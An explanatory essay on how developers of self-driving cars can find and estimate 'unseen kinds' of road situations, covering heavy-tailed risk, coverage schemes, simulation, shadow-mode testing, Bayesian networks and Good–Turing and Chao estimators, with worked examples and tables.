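Strigini sums up the second and third of these as an unchanged system that people use in an unchanged way (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, message to a system safety mailing list, December 2025).

When its assumptions hold, the bound on total risk includes unseen kinds of situation. If deer cross the test roads as often as they will cross the roads in later use, the total includes the risk from deer, even though nobody thought of deer. This is an advantage over a labelled test set. But the bound doesn't identify which kinds contribute to the total, and it applies only to a car that nobody repairs. In practice, developers repair whatever goes wrong, so they also need to know how much safer each repair makes the car.

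### Many rare kinds

Two hypothetical cars each fail once per million km on average. The first car's failures come from 10 kinds of situation, each of which it meets once per 10 million km. The second car's failures come from 100,000 kinds, each of which it meets once per 100 billion km. The overall rates are the same because 10 ÷ 10 million and 100,000 ÷ 100 billion both equal one in a million.

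Both cars now drive 10 million km. Afterwards, the developers repair every kind that caused a failure, and every repair works perfectly. The chance that a car has met a given kind is 1 − e^(−n/d), where n is the test distance and d is the average distance between encounters with that kind. For the first car this is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent. For the second it is 1 − e^(−0.0001), or 0.01 per cent. Because all of a car's kinds are equally common here, these figures are also the expected share of the failure rate that the repairs remove. Longer tests give the following results:

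| Test distance | 10 kinds: share of failure rate removed | 10 kinds: distance between remaining failures | 100,000 kinds: share of failure rate removed | 100,000 kinds: distance between remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million km | 63% | 2.7 million km | 0.01% | 1.0001 million km |
| 100 million km | 99.995% | 22 billion km | 0.1% | 1.001 million km |
| 1 billion km | Practically all | Practically no failures | 1% | 1.01 million km |

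In the first 10 million km, each car fails about ten times. The first car's failures include repeats, so its developers repair about six kinds. The second car's failures are almost certainly all different, so its developers repair about ten kinds but gain almost nothing from doing so. Early in the test, a list of failures would look much the same for both cars.

This example is adapted from *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop by Koopman (2018), a researcher on the safety of self-driving cars. He compared a car that faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, with one that faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, the first car has met every kind about ten times. The second has met only about 1 per cent of its kinds, and fixing those raises its average distance between surprises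 from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

A distribution has a heavy tail, or long tail, when rare events together make up a large part of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that if surprises on real roads follow such a distribution, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe.

The argument depends on the shape of the tail, and nobody has shown that real roads resemble the second car's. Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his slides. Some real kinds are also more common than others, so early repairs would deal with the common ones and achieve more than in the second example.

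The number of kinds also depends on how developers repair a failure. If they respond to a deer by adding the label "deer", elk remain an unseen kind. If they make the car brake for any large object in its path, they cover deer, elk, fallen trees and thousands of other kinds at once. The tail of unseen kinds might therefore be heavy under the first repair but short under the second.

But repairs don't always work. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the problem lies in training a single model to do the whole driving task, because developers then find it hard to work out which data will change an unwanted behavior.

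Koopman also points out that familiar things can combine into new situations. If a person rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car stops, lets her cross and drives on. But when a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car has to wait until he turns it to "slow". Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, so a list of its objects would not show that anything is missing.

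### Simulation and coverage

Simulation seems to avoid the distance problem, because a computer can run many virtual journeys at once without endangering anyone. It can also make rare events common, so a team worried about pedestrians with umbrellas at dusk can have one step into the road in every run.

A simulator's random generator can only combine the objects that people have put in its library. Koopman's slides make the same criticism of simulation and closed test tracks, which test only things that people have thought of. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adds that artificial data may differ from the real domain in realism or proportions, which increases the risk that unknown triggering conditions stay undetected.

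Tests drawn from recorded driving depend less on engineers' imagination because they can include events that no engineer would have invented. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a method that selects test scenarios from a large database of human driving, including everyday situations and rare, dangerous ones. But these tests cannot include anything the recorded drivers never encountered, and the researchers still have to decide which features make a scenario worth selecting.

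Dangerous events are also scarce in such recordings. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that traffic simulators built on ordinary driving data often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates because of this scarcity. It fits a curve, called a shifted power law, to the available data and finds that the curve predicts rare, risky behaviour well. If the data described braking force, for example, such a curve could estimate how often drivers brake harder than in any recording. The curve extends a known quantity to extreme values but doesn't add new kinds of object or event.

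Coverage measures have a similar limit because they show only how much of the described domain the tests have reached. For example, engineers may divide the domain into classes, each made up of inputs they expect the model to treat alike, and test at least one input from each class. Full coverage then means that the tests reached every class on the engineers' list.

A recent and more refined scheme shows both the value of coverage and its limit. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that a single failure rate for the whole domain hides weaknesses, because a camera system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. They divide the domain by a few features. Rain (yes or no), wind (low or high) and time (day or night) give eight situations, and each situation gets its own failure estimate and its own measure of uncertainty,

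u = W ÷ (N + W),

where N is the number of observations and W is a constant, typically 2 when there are two possible outcomes. With no observations, u is 1. With 998, it falls to 0.002. In a trial on an object detector for road scenes, the method exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden.

Suppose a deer runs onto the road on a dry, calm afternoon. Dry, calm and daytime is probably the situation with the most observations, so u is very low there. It is always either raining or dry, windy or calm, and day or night, so the eight situations cover every moment and leave no gap that might prompt the team to think of a deer. Herd and colleagues assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, and the deer makes this assumption false.

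Adding features would help only if one of them concerned animals. It would also spread the data more thinly, because 20 yes-or-no features already give more than a million possible situations. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, attribute the long-tail problem to the combination of rare dangerous events and a driving environment that varies in many ways at once.

Even a known change of conditions can require a new test. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) considers a system that detects objects by laser and discards detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A threshold that meets the safety target for near objects may not meet it for far ones, so developers have to test it on far objects too. They can do this because they have already identified far objects as a separate case and have data on them.

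### What open-road testing can and cannot find

Road testing can still reveal new kinds of situation, because real roads contain things that no engineer listed. Uber's operators met people crossing mid-block because they drove on real streets, and a developer who has never thought of deer may learn about them from one drive through a forest. The cars in the long-tail example also discover new kinds, but these may be few compared with the number that remain.

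Koopman's slides describe road testing as good for finding "easy" cases, but expensive and potentially dangerous. To halve the second car's failure rate, its developers would have to test for about 69 billion km, even if every repair worked perfectly. During that testing, people near the cars would be at risk each time a new failure was discovered.

Where and when the cars drive also limits what they encounter. Koopman's essay describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. More driving on the same streets in dry weather would have added few examples of people in raincoats.

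Someone must also notice what the car has missed. If the classifier returns "none" for a deer that stays on the verge, the car drives past without incident. The deer may be in the video, but developers will learn of the miss only if somebody reviews that footage or an operator takes over. A falling number of takeovers is weak evidence that few surprises remain. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns against using an extrapolated trend in takeovers to support safety claims.

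Finally, a fleet in service soon drives much further than the test cars did. Koopman notes that more vehicles, miles and cities mean more exposure to unusual situations. If 2,000 cars each drive 250 km a day, they cover the 11.5 million km of the earlier test in 23 days. If a kind of situation occurs on average once every 11.5 million km, the test cars had a 37 per cent chance of never meeting it, but the fleet would meet it about every three weeks on average.

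## How can unseen kinds be looked for before release?

Developers can look for unseen kinds by describing the domain, analysing hazards, studying recordings, running simulations and testing on the road. Engineers designed most of these methods to find triggering conditions of any sort, and Wan (2025) concludes in a master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, that no mature method exists even for that broader task. Finding unseen kinds is harder, because a method must lead a team that has never thought of deer to put "deer" on its list.

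### Structured models of the domain

Many teams start from a published taxonomy, a tree of general categories for describing roads and traffic. ISO 34503, a standard for describing operational design domains, has branches for scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Engineers go through the branches and list what each one contains where their vehicle will drive. A deer belongs under "dynamic elements", and the heading may prompt somebody to think of other things that move. But the taxonomy has to suit many vehicles and places, so engineers have to fill in most of the specifics themselves.

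More pointed questions can help. In *From Abstract to Action*, Hillen, Reich and colleagues (2026) adapted the ISO 34503 taxonomy for a hazard analysis of an automated delivery vehicle at city intersections. They wrote guide questions based on what a good hazard analysis has to achieve, and engineers used these to refine the general categories. With the questions, the engineers identified critical elements that the general taxonomy alone had not brought up, and industry experts found the refined version better structured. Hillen and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee complete coverage. A question such as "What could enter the lane from behind a hedge?" may remind an engineer of deer she has seen but never connected with the project, though it can't remind her of something she has never heard of.

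Software can also search a domain model. Wan's tool stores scenarios, system weaknesses and hazardous manoeuvres in an ontology (here, a formal map of concepts and their relations) and generates triggering conditions from it. A tool that combines 10 kinds of weather, 20 kinds of object and 15 manoeuvres can list 3,000 situations, but none will include a deer if deer is not among the 20 objects. Adding deer as a twenty-first object would add 150 situations.

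The same limit applies when developers use an ontology to check their training data. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for a model that recognises emergency vehicles. A dataset passes if it contains enough examples of every variation in the ontology. This check would expose a dataset with too few ambulances, but if the ontology leaves out paramedics on motorcycles, a dataset without them can still pass.

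An incomplete domain model is still useful. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) weighted the methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctions, by how strongly the standard recommends each one. By that measure, engineers who have a specification but can't read the program's inner workings can still do 97 per cent of the recommended testing, compared with only about half for engineers who can read the inner workings but have no specification. They doubt that anyone can completely specify a human category such as "pedestrian", because people learn such categories partly from examples, so they propose partial specifications instead.

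Describing dangers more abstractly can help a model cover more situations. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) gives the example that less friction between tyre and road makes a car less manoeuvrable, and pairs it with the principle of driving more slowly on a wet road. Slowing down is just as useful on spilled grain, whether or not anybody has listed grain. A team can prepare for some unseen kinds without naming them, as with a car that brakes for any large object, provided it describes the danger broadly enough and the sensors can detect it.

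Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, combine such causal relations with probabilities and explicit safety constraints. In a structural causal model, an equation gives each quantity as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. For the camera car, one equation might be

missed = f(rain, distance, noise).

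Engineers can change the rain in this equation and calculate the effect on missed objects. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, contrasts this equation with models that AI systems learn for prediction. Such a model may learn that poor visibility and collisions occur together, but an assurance engineer needs to know how worsening visibility affects safety.

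The noise term stands for every cause the modellers left out, so a deer can affect the result through it, but the equation doesn't show that deer are among those causes. If the noise is large or follows a pattern, engineers have a reason to look for a missing cause.

### Starting from the harm

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm instead of the surroundings. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision, and draw the system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. Then they look for reasons the controller might act in those dangerous ways.

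In the camera car, one command is "brake", and withholding it is dangerous whenever the car is about to hit something. The program might withhold it because dirt covers the camera, or because the classifier returned "none" and the program treats the lane as empty. For the second cause, the analysts have to ask which objects could lead the classifier to return "none". One answer is "anything that is neither a car nor a pedestrian", which includes the deer even if the analysts never thought of deer.

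The analysis depends on the list of losses, which people also write. A car that drives over a fire hose may cut off the water at a burning house without colliding with anything. If the list contains only collisions, the analysis will probably not cover fire hoses.

ISO 21448 recommends exploratory methods such as STPA when engineers don't understand well enough how the system interacts with its surroundings. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) object that STPA doesn't quantify these interactions, and they use Bayesian networks to do so.

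### What the "unknown" entry does

Gansch and Adee present their network for the camera as an extension of fault tree analysis. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and traces it back to basic causes, usually failures, joined by "and" and "or". This works poorly for the deer, because no part of the car has failed. The network instead allows the object on the road to be a car (0.6), a pedestrian (0.3) or something unknown (0.1). Multiplying these figures by the classifier's probabilities for each object gives the share of all encounters that falls into each combination:

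| Classifier's report | Really a car | Really a pedestrian | Really unknown | Total | Chance that the object is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Car" | 0.54 | 0.0015 | 0 | 0.5415 | 0% |
| "Pedestrian" | 0.003 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.273 | 0% |
| "Car or pedestrian" | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.065 | 31% |
| "None" | 0.027 | 0.0135 | 0.07 | 0.1105 | 63% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For the output "none",

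P(unknown | "none") = 0.07 ÷ 0.1105 ≈ 0.63.

The column for unknown objects adds up to 0.09 instead of 0.1 because of an error in the original probabilities. Gansch and Adee's 2020 conference version has the same figures as their preprint, so where the missing share belongs remains unclear. The result rises from 63 per cent to 66 per cent (0.08 ÷ 0.1205) if all of the missing share belongs under "none", and doesn't change if it belongs elsewhere. The two zeros are more doubtful, because a deer seen from the front could plausibly be labelled "pedestrian". If the missing share belongs under that label, unknown objects make up 3.5 per cent of all "pedestrian" reports.

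With the "unknown" entry, the analysts have to decide what the car will do about an object outside both categories. They can see that "none" is the likely output and that the car will not brake, and they can change this before anyone knows what the object might be, although the entry doesn't help them identify particular kinds, such as deer, in advance.

One objection is that the 0.1 has no data behind it. Developers often fill in such a network by counting labelled examples, but if nobody has labelled an unknown object, the count is zero and so is the estimated probability. The 0.1 is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. If cars remain twice as common as pedestrians and the classifier's probabilities stay the same, other starting values give these results:

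| Assumed share of unknown objects | Share among objects reported as "none" | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 6 times |
| 1% | 14% | 14 times |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times |

We can therefore infer little about real roads from the 63 per cent. The right-hand column is more useful because it gives a reason to search among the objects the classifier reports as "none". A reviewer who looks at 1,000 of these objects would find many more unseen kinds than one who looks at 1,000 objects picked at random, even if unseen kinds are very rare. This assumes that the classifier reports "none" far more often for unknown objects than for familiar ones.

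The network also covers only moments when an object is present. A real classifier also returns "none" for empty road, and does so most of the time. To find the objects it missed, developers need another sign that something was there, such as a radar echo, the driver braking or a person spotting the object in the video.

### Looking for what a model cannot explain

In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) built a Bayesian network of known triggering conditions for lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Two experts chose the conditions, and their list was assumed to be complete. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee and colleagues tested that assumption against recordings from a car with four lidars, driven mostly on European highways.

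In the experts' network, an object is more or less likely to be missed depending on whether another object hides it, whether it lies partly outside the field of view, and how strongly surfaces reflect. Weather and light act through the reflections. The search for missing conditions then goes as follows:

1. A program estimates the network's probabilities by counting in 80 per cent of the data. If the lidar system missed 30 of 1,000 fully visible objects, for example, the estimate for such objects is 3 per cent.
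2. For each object in the other 20 per cent, the program looks up how probable the actual outcome was. A miss is surprising if the network gave it a probability of 3 per cent.
3. It calculates a p-value, the share of outcomes in the first part of the data that were at least as improbable.
4. It flags a scene if more than 5 per cent of the objects in it have p-values below 0.05. In a scene with 20 objects, two surprising outcomes are enough.
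5. The experts look at the flagged scenes and suggest what the network may lack.
6. They add a suggestion to the network and repeat the test. If fewer scenes are flagged, the suggestion probably explains something.

The program flagged an average of 3.7 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. For closer examination, Adee and colleagues chose the random divisions of the data that gave the most flagged scenes. In the test for missed objects, the experts looked at 62 scenes and found at least one new explanation in 33 of them. They listed ten explanations, from dense traffic and vehicle size (20 scenes each) to cars loaded on a trailer (five) and construction (two).

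Adee and colleagues tested three of the ten:

| Suggested condition | Scenes in which experts saw it | Change in the number of flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 20 | −25% | Accepted |
| Highway or city | 7 | −4% | Inconclusive |
| Whether a vehicle is parked, stopped or moving | 11 | +29% | Rejected |

The comparison of highway and city roads was weak because fewer than one in 200 data points came from the city. Several other suggestions, including the cars on a trailer, could not be tested because the data had no labels for them.

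Lidar engineers already knew that vehicles hide one another in dense traffic, although such traffic was new to the network. Cars on a trailer come closer to an unseen kind, since a system that relies on cars being on the road may not correctly interpret one car above another. The experts could already describe both situations and used the program only to find where to look.

The method can reveal something that nobody on the team had considered, because people look at the flagged scenes. One of the ten suggestions was that the labels were wrong, which no calculation from those labels could have established. But the experts see only the scenes that are flagged. An object counts as "missed" only if it is in the labelled data and the lidar system didn't detect it. If the labelling instructions leave out animals, an undetected deer doesn't count as a miss, and the experts will see it only if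 something else in the scene was surprising.

Adee and colleagues also assume that rare situations occur in the test data but not in the data used for counting. But they divided the recordings at random, so both parts may have contained the same rare situations, which would then look less surprising. They accept that their network may be incomplete even after many rounds.

### Asking people outside the team

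The two lidar experts probably shared much of their training, and people with the same education tend to overlook the same things. A team can bring in others who know the roads differently, such as ambulance drivers, road workers, farmers, wheelchair users and local residents. Gansch and Adee cite a magazine article about self-driving cars and kangaroos. An Australian lorry driver would quickly mention kangaroos, which a team in Stuttgart might well leave out of its description of the domain.

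A simple calculation shows why it matters who the reviewers are. If each of k reviewers independently thinks of a certain kind with probability r, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − r)^k.

If ten engineers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of thinking of kangaroos, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. With fifty such engineers it falls to about 8 per cent, although colleagues' ideas are unlikely to be independent. A local driver with a 90 per cent chance of thinking of kangaroos would, alone, reduce the chance of missing them to 10 per cent.

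Reviewers outside the team can supply a category that is missing from the team's vocabulary, which desk-based methods do only by luck. These reviewers need time and a concrete task. A resident who reads a long list of sensor requirements may not realise that nobody has considered the cattle that cross her road every evening. She is more likely to mention them if someone drives the route with her and asks what surprises visitors. Even then, outsiders can report only what somebody has already seen, so they could not have reported COVID-19 in 2018.

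### Sampling near the boundary between categories

Testers can also use the classifier's scores to choose which images people should examine. They select images near the boundary between two categories, where both categories get almost the same score, for instance 0.51 for "pedestrian" and 0.49 for "car". People label these images, and the developers add them to the training data. This often improves the classifier more than adding the same number of random images would, because each label goes to an image that is difficult for it to classify.

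The search finds borderline cases of familiar categories, such as a person on a mobility scooter. If the labellers disagree about how to label the person, the team may decide to add a category to the list. This fits Salay and Czarnecki's point that people need examples to settle what a category includes.

An image of a deer may be far from any decision boundary. If the classifier gave it a score of 0.98 for "none", testers who sample only near the boundary would never see it. Vonderhaar and colleagues warn that a model can be fairly confident about an object from a class absent from its training data. Sampling near the boundary would then find fewer deer than sampling at random, because it skips the images on which the classifier is confidently wrong.

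### Searching in simulation

A simulator lets developers test a suspected condition by itself. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes a procedure that begins with a long list of potential triggering conditions taken from standards and the technical literature. Engineers run a scenario with and without a condition, such as rain, and compare the driving function's performance. If the results differ, they treat the condition as an actual triggering condition and can vary it to find the level at which it begins to affect performance. According to the paper, however, the real world has infinitely many triggering conditions, and nobody can cover them all by hand.

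Other programs search for dangerous behaviour instead of working through a list. Many of them pick a road user in a simulated scene and change its movements until it endangers the automated car. In *CounterScene*, Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods for choosing this road user by rules of thumb and for making scenes less realistic as they become more dangerous. They instead look for the interactions that cause the danger by estimating what would have happened if a road user had behaved differently. This may reveal a pattern of merging cars that no engineer has imagined, but it does not introduce a new kind of road user.

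A simulator can show only what its library and training data allow, so it can't show a deer if they don't cover deer. A team could partly avoid this problem by filling the simulated road with solid objects of random shape and size. If the car stops for all of them, it will probably stop for a deer standing in the lane. The objects would be less useful for testing how the car responds to smoke, which isn't solid, or to a running deer, because someone would also have to choose how the objects move.

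### Running the system silently on real roads

In silent testing, also called shadow mode, a human drives while the automated system receives the sensor data and calculates what it would do, without controlling the steering or brakes. A program compares the system's plan with what the driver does and saves the sensor data when the two differ clearly. Developers then review the recordings.

Suppose a deer steps into the lane. The driver brakes, but the classifier returns "none" and the automated system plans to continue at 80 km/h. The program saves the recording because the driver's action differs from the plan, a difference it can detect without a label for deer. A developer who watches the video sees the deer, and so finds the missing category because the driver reacted to it. Since the driver controls the car, the search exposes nobody to the automated system's mistakes, unlike an ordinary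 road test.

Silent testing can use customers' cars, which makes it practical to cover long distances. If 10,000 cars each drive 40 km a day, they cover the 11.5 million km of the earlier road test in 29 days.

Finding an unseen kind among the recordings is harder. Drivers also brake because they have missed a turn or want to look at a house. At one clear difference per 100 km, the cars would save 115,000 recordings in those 29 days. A kind of situation that occurs once in 11.5 million km might appear in only one of them. A statistical filter that kept 3.7 per cent of the recordings, as in the lidar study, would leave about 4,300 to watch and might discard the one that shows the unseen kind.

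The method also depends on the driver's reaction. If she fails to notice black ice, or sees a deer on the verge and rightly drives on, her behaviour may match the system's plan and the program saves nothing. If she brakes for a deer, the recording can't show what would have happened with the automated system in control. It might have recognised the deer half a second after she did and still stopped in time. To find out, developers have to simulate the rest of the encounter, and they can only guess how the deer would have reacted to the car.

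### Comparing the methods

Developers have little evidence for choosing between search methods. Hillen and colleagues compared two taxonomies within the same kind of hazard analysis, so their result doesn't show whether either would find more than silent testing or a day with local drivers. The lidar study reports ten suggested conditions, of which three were tested and one was accepted, but it includes no competing method. The experts might also have thought of dense traffic if they had looked at 62 randomly chosen scenes. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, suggest that several extensions to conventional assurance could narrow the gaps if engineers combined them. Combining methods makes sense if they overlook different things, which a direct comparison would have to establish.

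An experiment to compare search methods seems feasible. Organisers could ask several teams who have never been to the Australian outback to prepare an automated car for its roads, giving each team one search method and the same number of working hours. They could then compare each team's list with what local drivers and road authorities know. Teams would score for listing kangaroos, emus and lorries with four trailers, and would lose time on false leads. The exercise would measure how well each method finds kinds that are new to a team but known to others. It could not measure how well a method finds kinds that nobody knows yet, because the organisers would have no list of answers to mark against.

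## Can the chance of meeting an unseen kind be estimated?

A team that has searched for unseen kinds before release still has to judge how much the search missed. Dow holds that the team can't express this as a probability because it doesn't know the full range of possible outcomes. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a further problem, the "uncertainty escalator", in which someone can question whether a probability is statistically significant, then whether anybody knows enough about the underlying structure to judge its significance, and so on without end.

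Statisticians can partly get around this problem by asking how likely the next encounter is to belong to any kind not yet recorded, without specifying which. Its kind will be either "already recorded" or "new", and the team knows both possibilities in advance.

### Counting the kinds seen once

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for this, which he credited to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability U that the next observation is of a new kind is

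U ≈ f₁ ÷ n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among them.

Suppose test cars have recorded 20,000 unusual encounters, such as mattresses on the road and police horses. Reviewers sort them into 340 kinds, of which 60 appear once and 20 appear twice. The estimated chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is 60 ÷ 20,000, or 0.3 per cent, which is about one in 333. If the cars recorded one unusual encounter per 500 km, they drove 10 million km, and a new kind should appear about every 167,000 km.

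This works because an encounter removed at random from the record can stand in for the next one. Its kind is missing from the other 19,999 only if it was recorded once, which is true of 60 of the 20,000 encounters. The reviewers can use the kinds seen only once to estimate how often new kinds turn up, without naming any missing kind.

The algebra gives the same result. If a kind has probability p in each encounter, then averaged over many samples

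f₁ ÷ n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ and U = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ,

where both sums run over all kinds, seen and unseen. The terms differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for a rare kind. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose f₁ ÷ n as a test of whether software is ready for release. They call it a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, 25 observations gave a mean estimate of 29.3 per cent against a true mean of 27.7 per cent, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 per cent of samples. With 100 observations, this rose to 89 per cent. A developer who uses the estimate as an upper limit needs to add a margin for sampling error.

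For independent encounters, the standard error is about √(f₁ + 2f₂) ÷ n, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. In the example this is √100 ÷ 20,000, or 0.05 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. A guarantee that holds for any distribution of kinds is much weaker. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a paper on why language models invent facts, restates one such result, that the probability of the unseen share exceeding its average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). With 20,000 encounters and a 5 per cent chance of error, ε is 1.2 percentage points, four times the estimate.

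A better formula would not remove this difficulty. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) presents an estimator with less bias than Good–Turing, but in the example the bias is only about 0.00001 per cent. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains a more basic limit, which is that no estimator of the unseen share is consistent for every distribution. For some distributions, the ratio of the estimate to the true share does not converge to 1, however much data a team collects. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how rare the rarest kinds are, which is a form of the knowledge of underlying structure that Dow demands.

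### How many kinds are missing?

The statistician Anne Chao developed a companion formula for the number of unseen kinds:

f₁² ÷ (2f₂) = 60² ÷ (2 × 20) = 90.

The team should therefore expect at least 430 kinds in all. This estimate is accurate if the rare kinds are all equally common, and too low if some are much rarer than others. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) describes the estimate as an approximation to the lowest number of species consistent with the sample.

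The true number could be far higher. If 90 unseen kinds together made up 0.3 per cent of encounters, each would occur about once in 30,000. But similar counts could arise if most of the 0.3 per cent were spread over 90,000 kinds, each occurring once in 30 million, and the kinds seen twice were somewhat more common. Another 20,000 encounters would help distinguish the cases. In the first, the team would find about 44 of the 90 kinds, and the unseen share would fall to 0.15 per cent. In the second, it would find about 60 new kinds, and the share would hardly change. Koopman's two cars differ in the same way, and a single estimate can't distinguish them.

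### What counts as a kind

Both formulas depend on how the reviewers divide up their encounters. Suppose 30 of the 60 kinds seen once are different animals. If the reviewers merge them into "large animal", they have one kind seen 30 times. They could also split kinds by weather and time of day, or go on until no two encounters are alike:

| Division of the same 20,000 encounters | Kinds | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Chao's lower bound |
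|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is "something unusual" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |
| The 30 animals merged | 311 | 30 | 20 | 0.15% | 23 |
| Original list | 340 | 60 | 20 | 0.3% | 90 |
| Split by weather and time of day | 900 | 240 | 80 | 1.2% | 360 |
| Every detail matters | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 100% | – |

(Chao's formula needs at least one kind seen twice.)

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) divided 1,533 recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 states by activity, then into 44 by adding the tilt of the sensor, then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. The finer divisions put a larger share of the recordings into states with too few examples.

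In a very fine division of another set of recordings, 94.9 per cent fell into states with fewer than five examples. The figure was the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Pal and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the problem is general in machine learning, but it is weak evidence, because any small dataset will produce a high figure if it is divided finely enough. In their reported results, they also use observed frequencies as probabilities, which gives a state that never occurred a probability of zero. The figures therefore measure how sparse the data are and do not estimate the unseen share, as Good–Turing does.

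A sensible choice is to group encounters that the system handles in the same way for the same reason. Deer and elk can share an entry if the car brakes for any large animal, but they need separate entries if its radar detects elk and not deer. The team should make this choice before it counts, because merging entries later can halve the estimate without making the car safer.

### Where the count can go wrong

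The encounters must also be independent. Suppose ten test cars pass the same overturned lorry. The record then contains ten sightings of that kind from a single event, so the estimate is too low. Conversely, one flooded street may produce floating bins, people wading and a canoe, which add three kinds seen once and raise the estimate. Reviewers can reduce both errors by counting events instead of sightings. The wearable data have a similar weakness, because they came from two people and each five-second stretch overlapped the next by half.

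As in the test-distance calculation, conditions must also stay the same, and the test must sample them fairly. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, note that five hours on an Alaskan highway add less to a picture of real driving than scenes collected at the Gate of India. A count that is accurate for Alaska may be useless in Mumbai. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas advise against using a defect archive that covers many software releases, because each release changes the sampled population.

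Finally, the estimate depends on somebody noticing each new kind. If the camera car's own classifier labelled the images, it would label the deer "none", as it would thousands of other images. No label would appear just once, so the estimate would be zero. Human recorders also confuse kinds. In ecological simulations, *Richness estimation with species identity error* (2020) found that misidentified species made a Chao estimate too low.

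Clerical mistakes can have the opposite effect. If a labeller types "dear" for "deer", the list gains a kind seen once. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) deals with such false entries. Sixty of them in 20,000 recordings would double the estimated chance of a new kind to 0.6 per cent and quadruple Chao's figure to 360. A second person should therefore check every kind that appears only once, which here means 60 recordings.

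### From frequency to harm

The Good–Turing estimate counts all new kinds equally, whether a plastic flamingo on the verge or a child in a cardboard box. In the example, the cars meet a new kind every 167,000 km. If one such encounter in a hundred causes a collision, new kinds cause one collision per 16.7 million km, which meets the earlier target of 3.85 million km between collisions. If half of them do, new kinds cause one per 333,000 km, which falls far short of the target.

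The team could assume the worst and count every new kind as a collision. It could then accept no more than two or three kinds seen only once in 10 million km, even before allowing for sampling error. Pal and colleagues propose weighting states by risk, and in their illustration a fall counts five times as much as walking. This works for states that somebody has listed, but a team has no basis for weighting a kind it has never considered.

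### Software testing as the discovery of species

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought these methods from ecology into software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of generated inputs to other software in order to expose faults. Böhme treats each input as an animal caught in a survey, and the path it takes through the software as its species. He ran a fuzzer called AFL on a widely used image-processing library, with these results:

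| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |

No input had crashed the library. A new kind of crash would also count as a new species, so the chance that the next input reveals such a crash is at most the chance that it reveals a new species. This upper limit does not measure how serious a crash would be, and it applies only to inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files.

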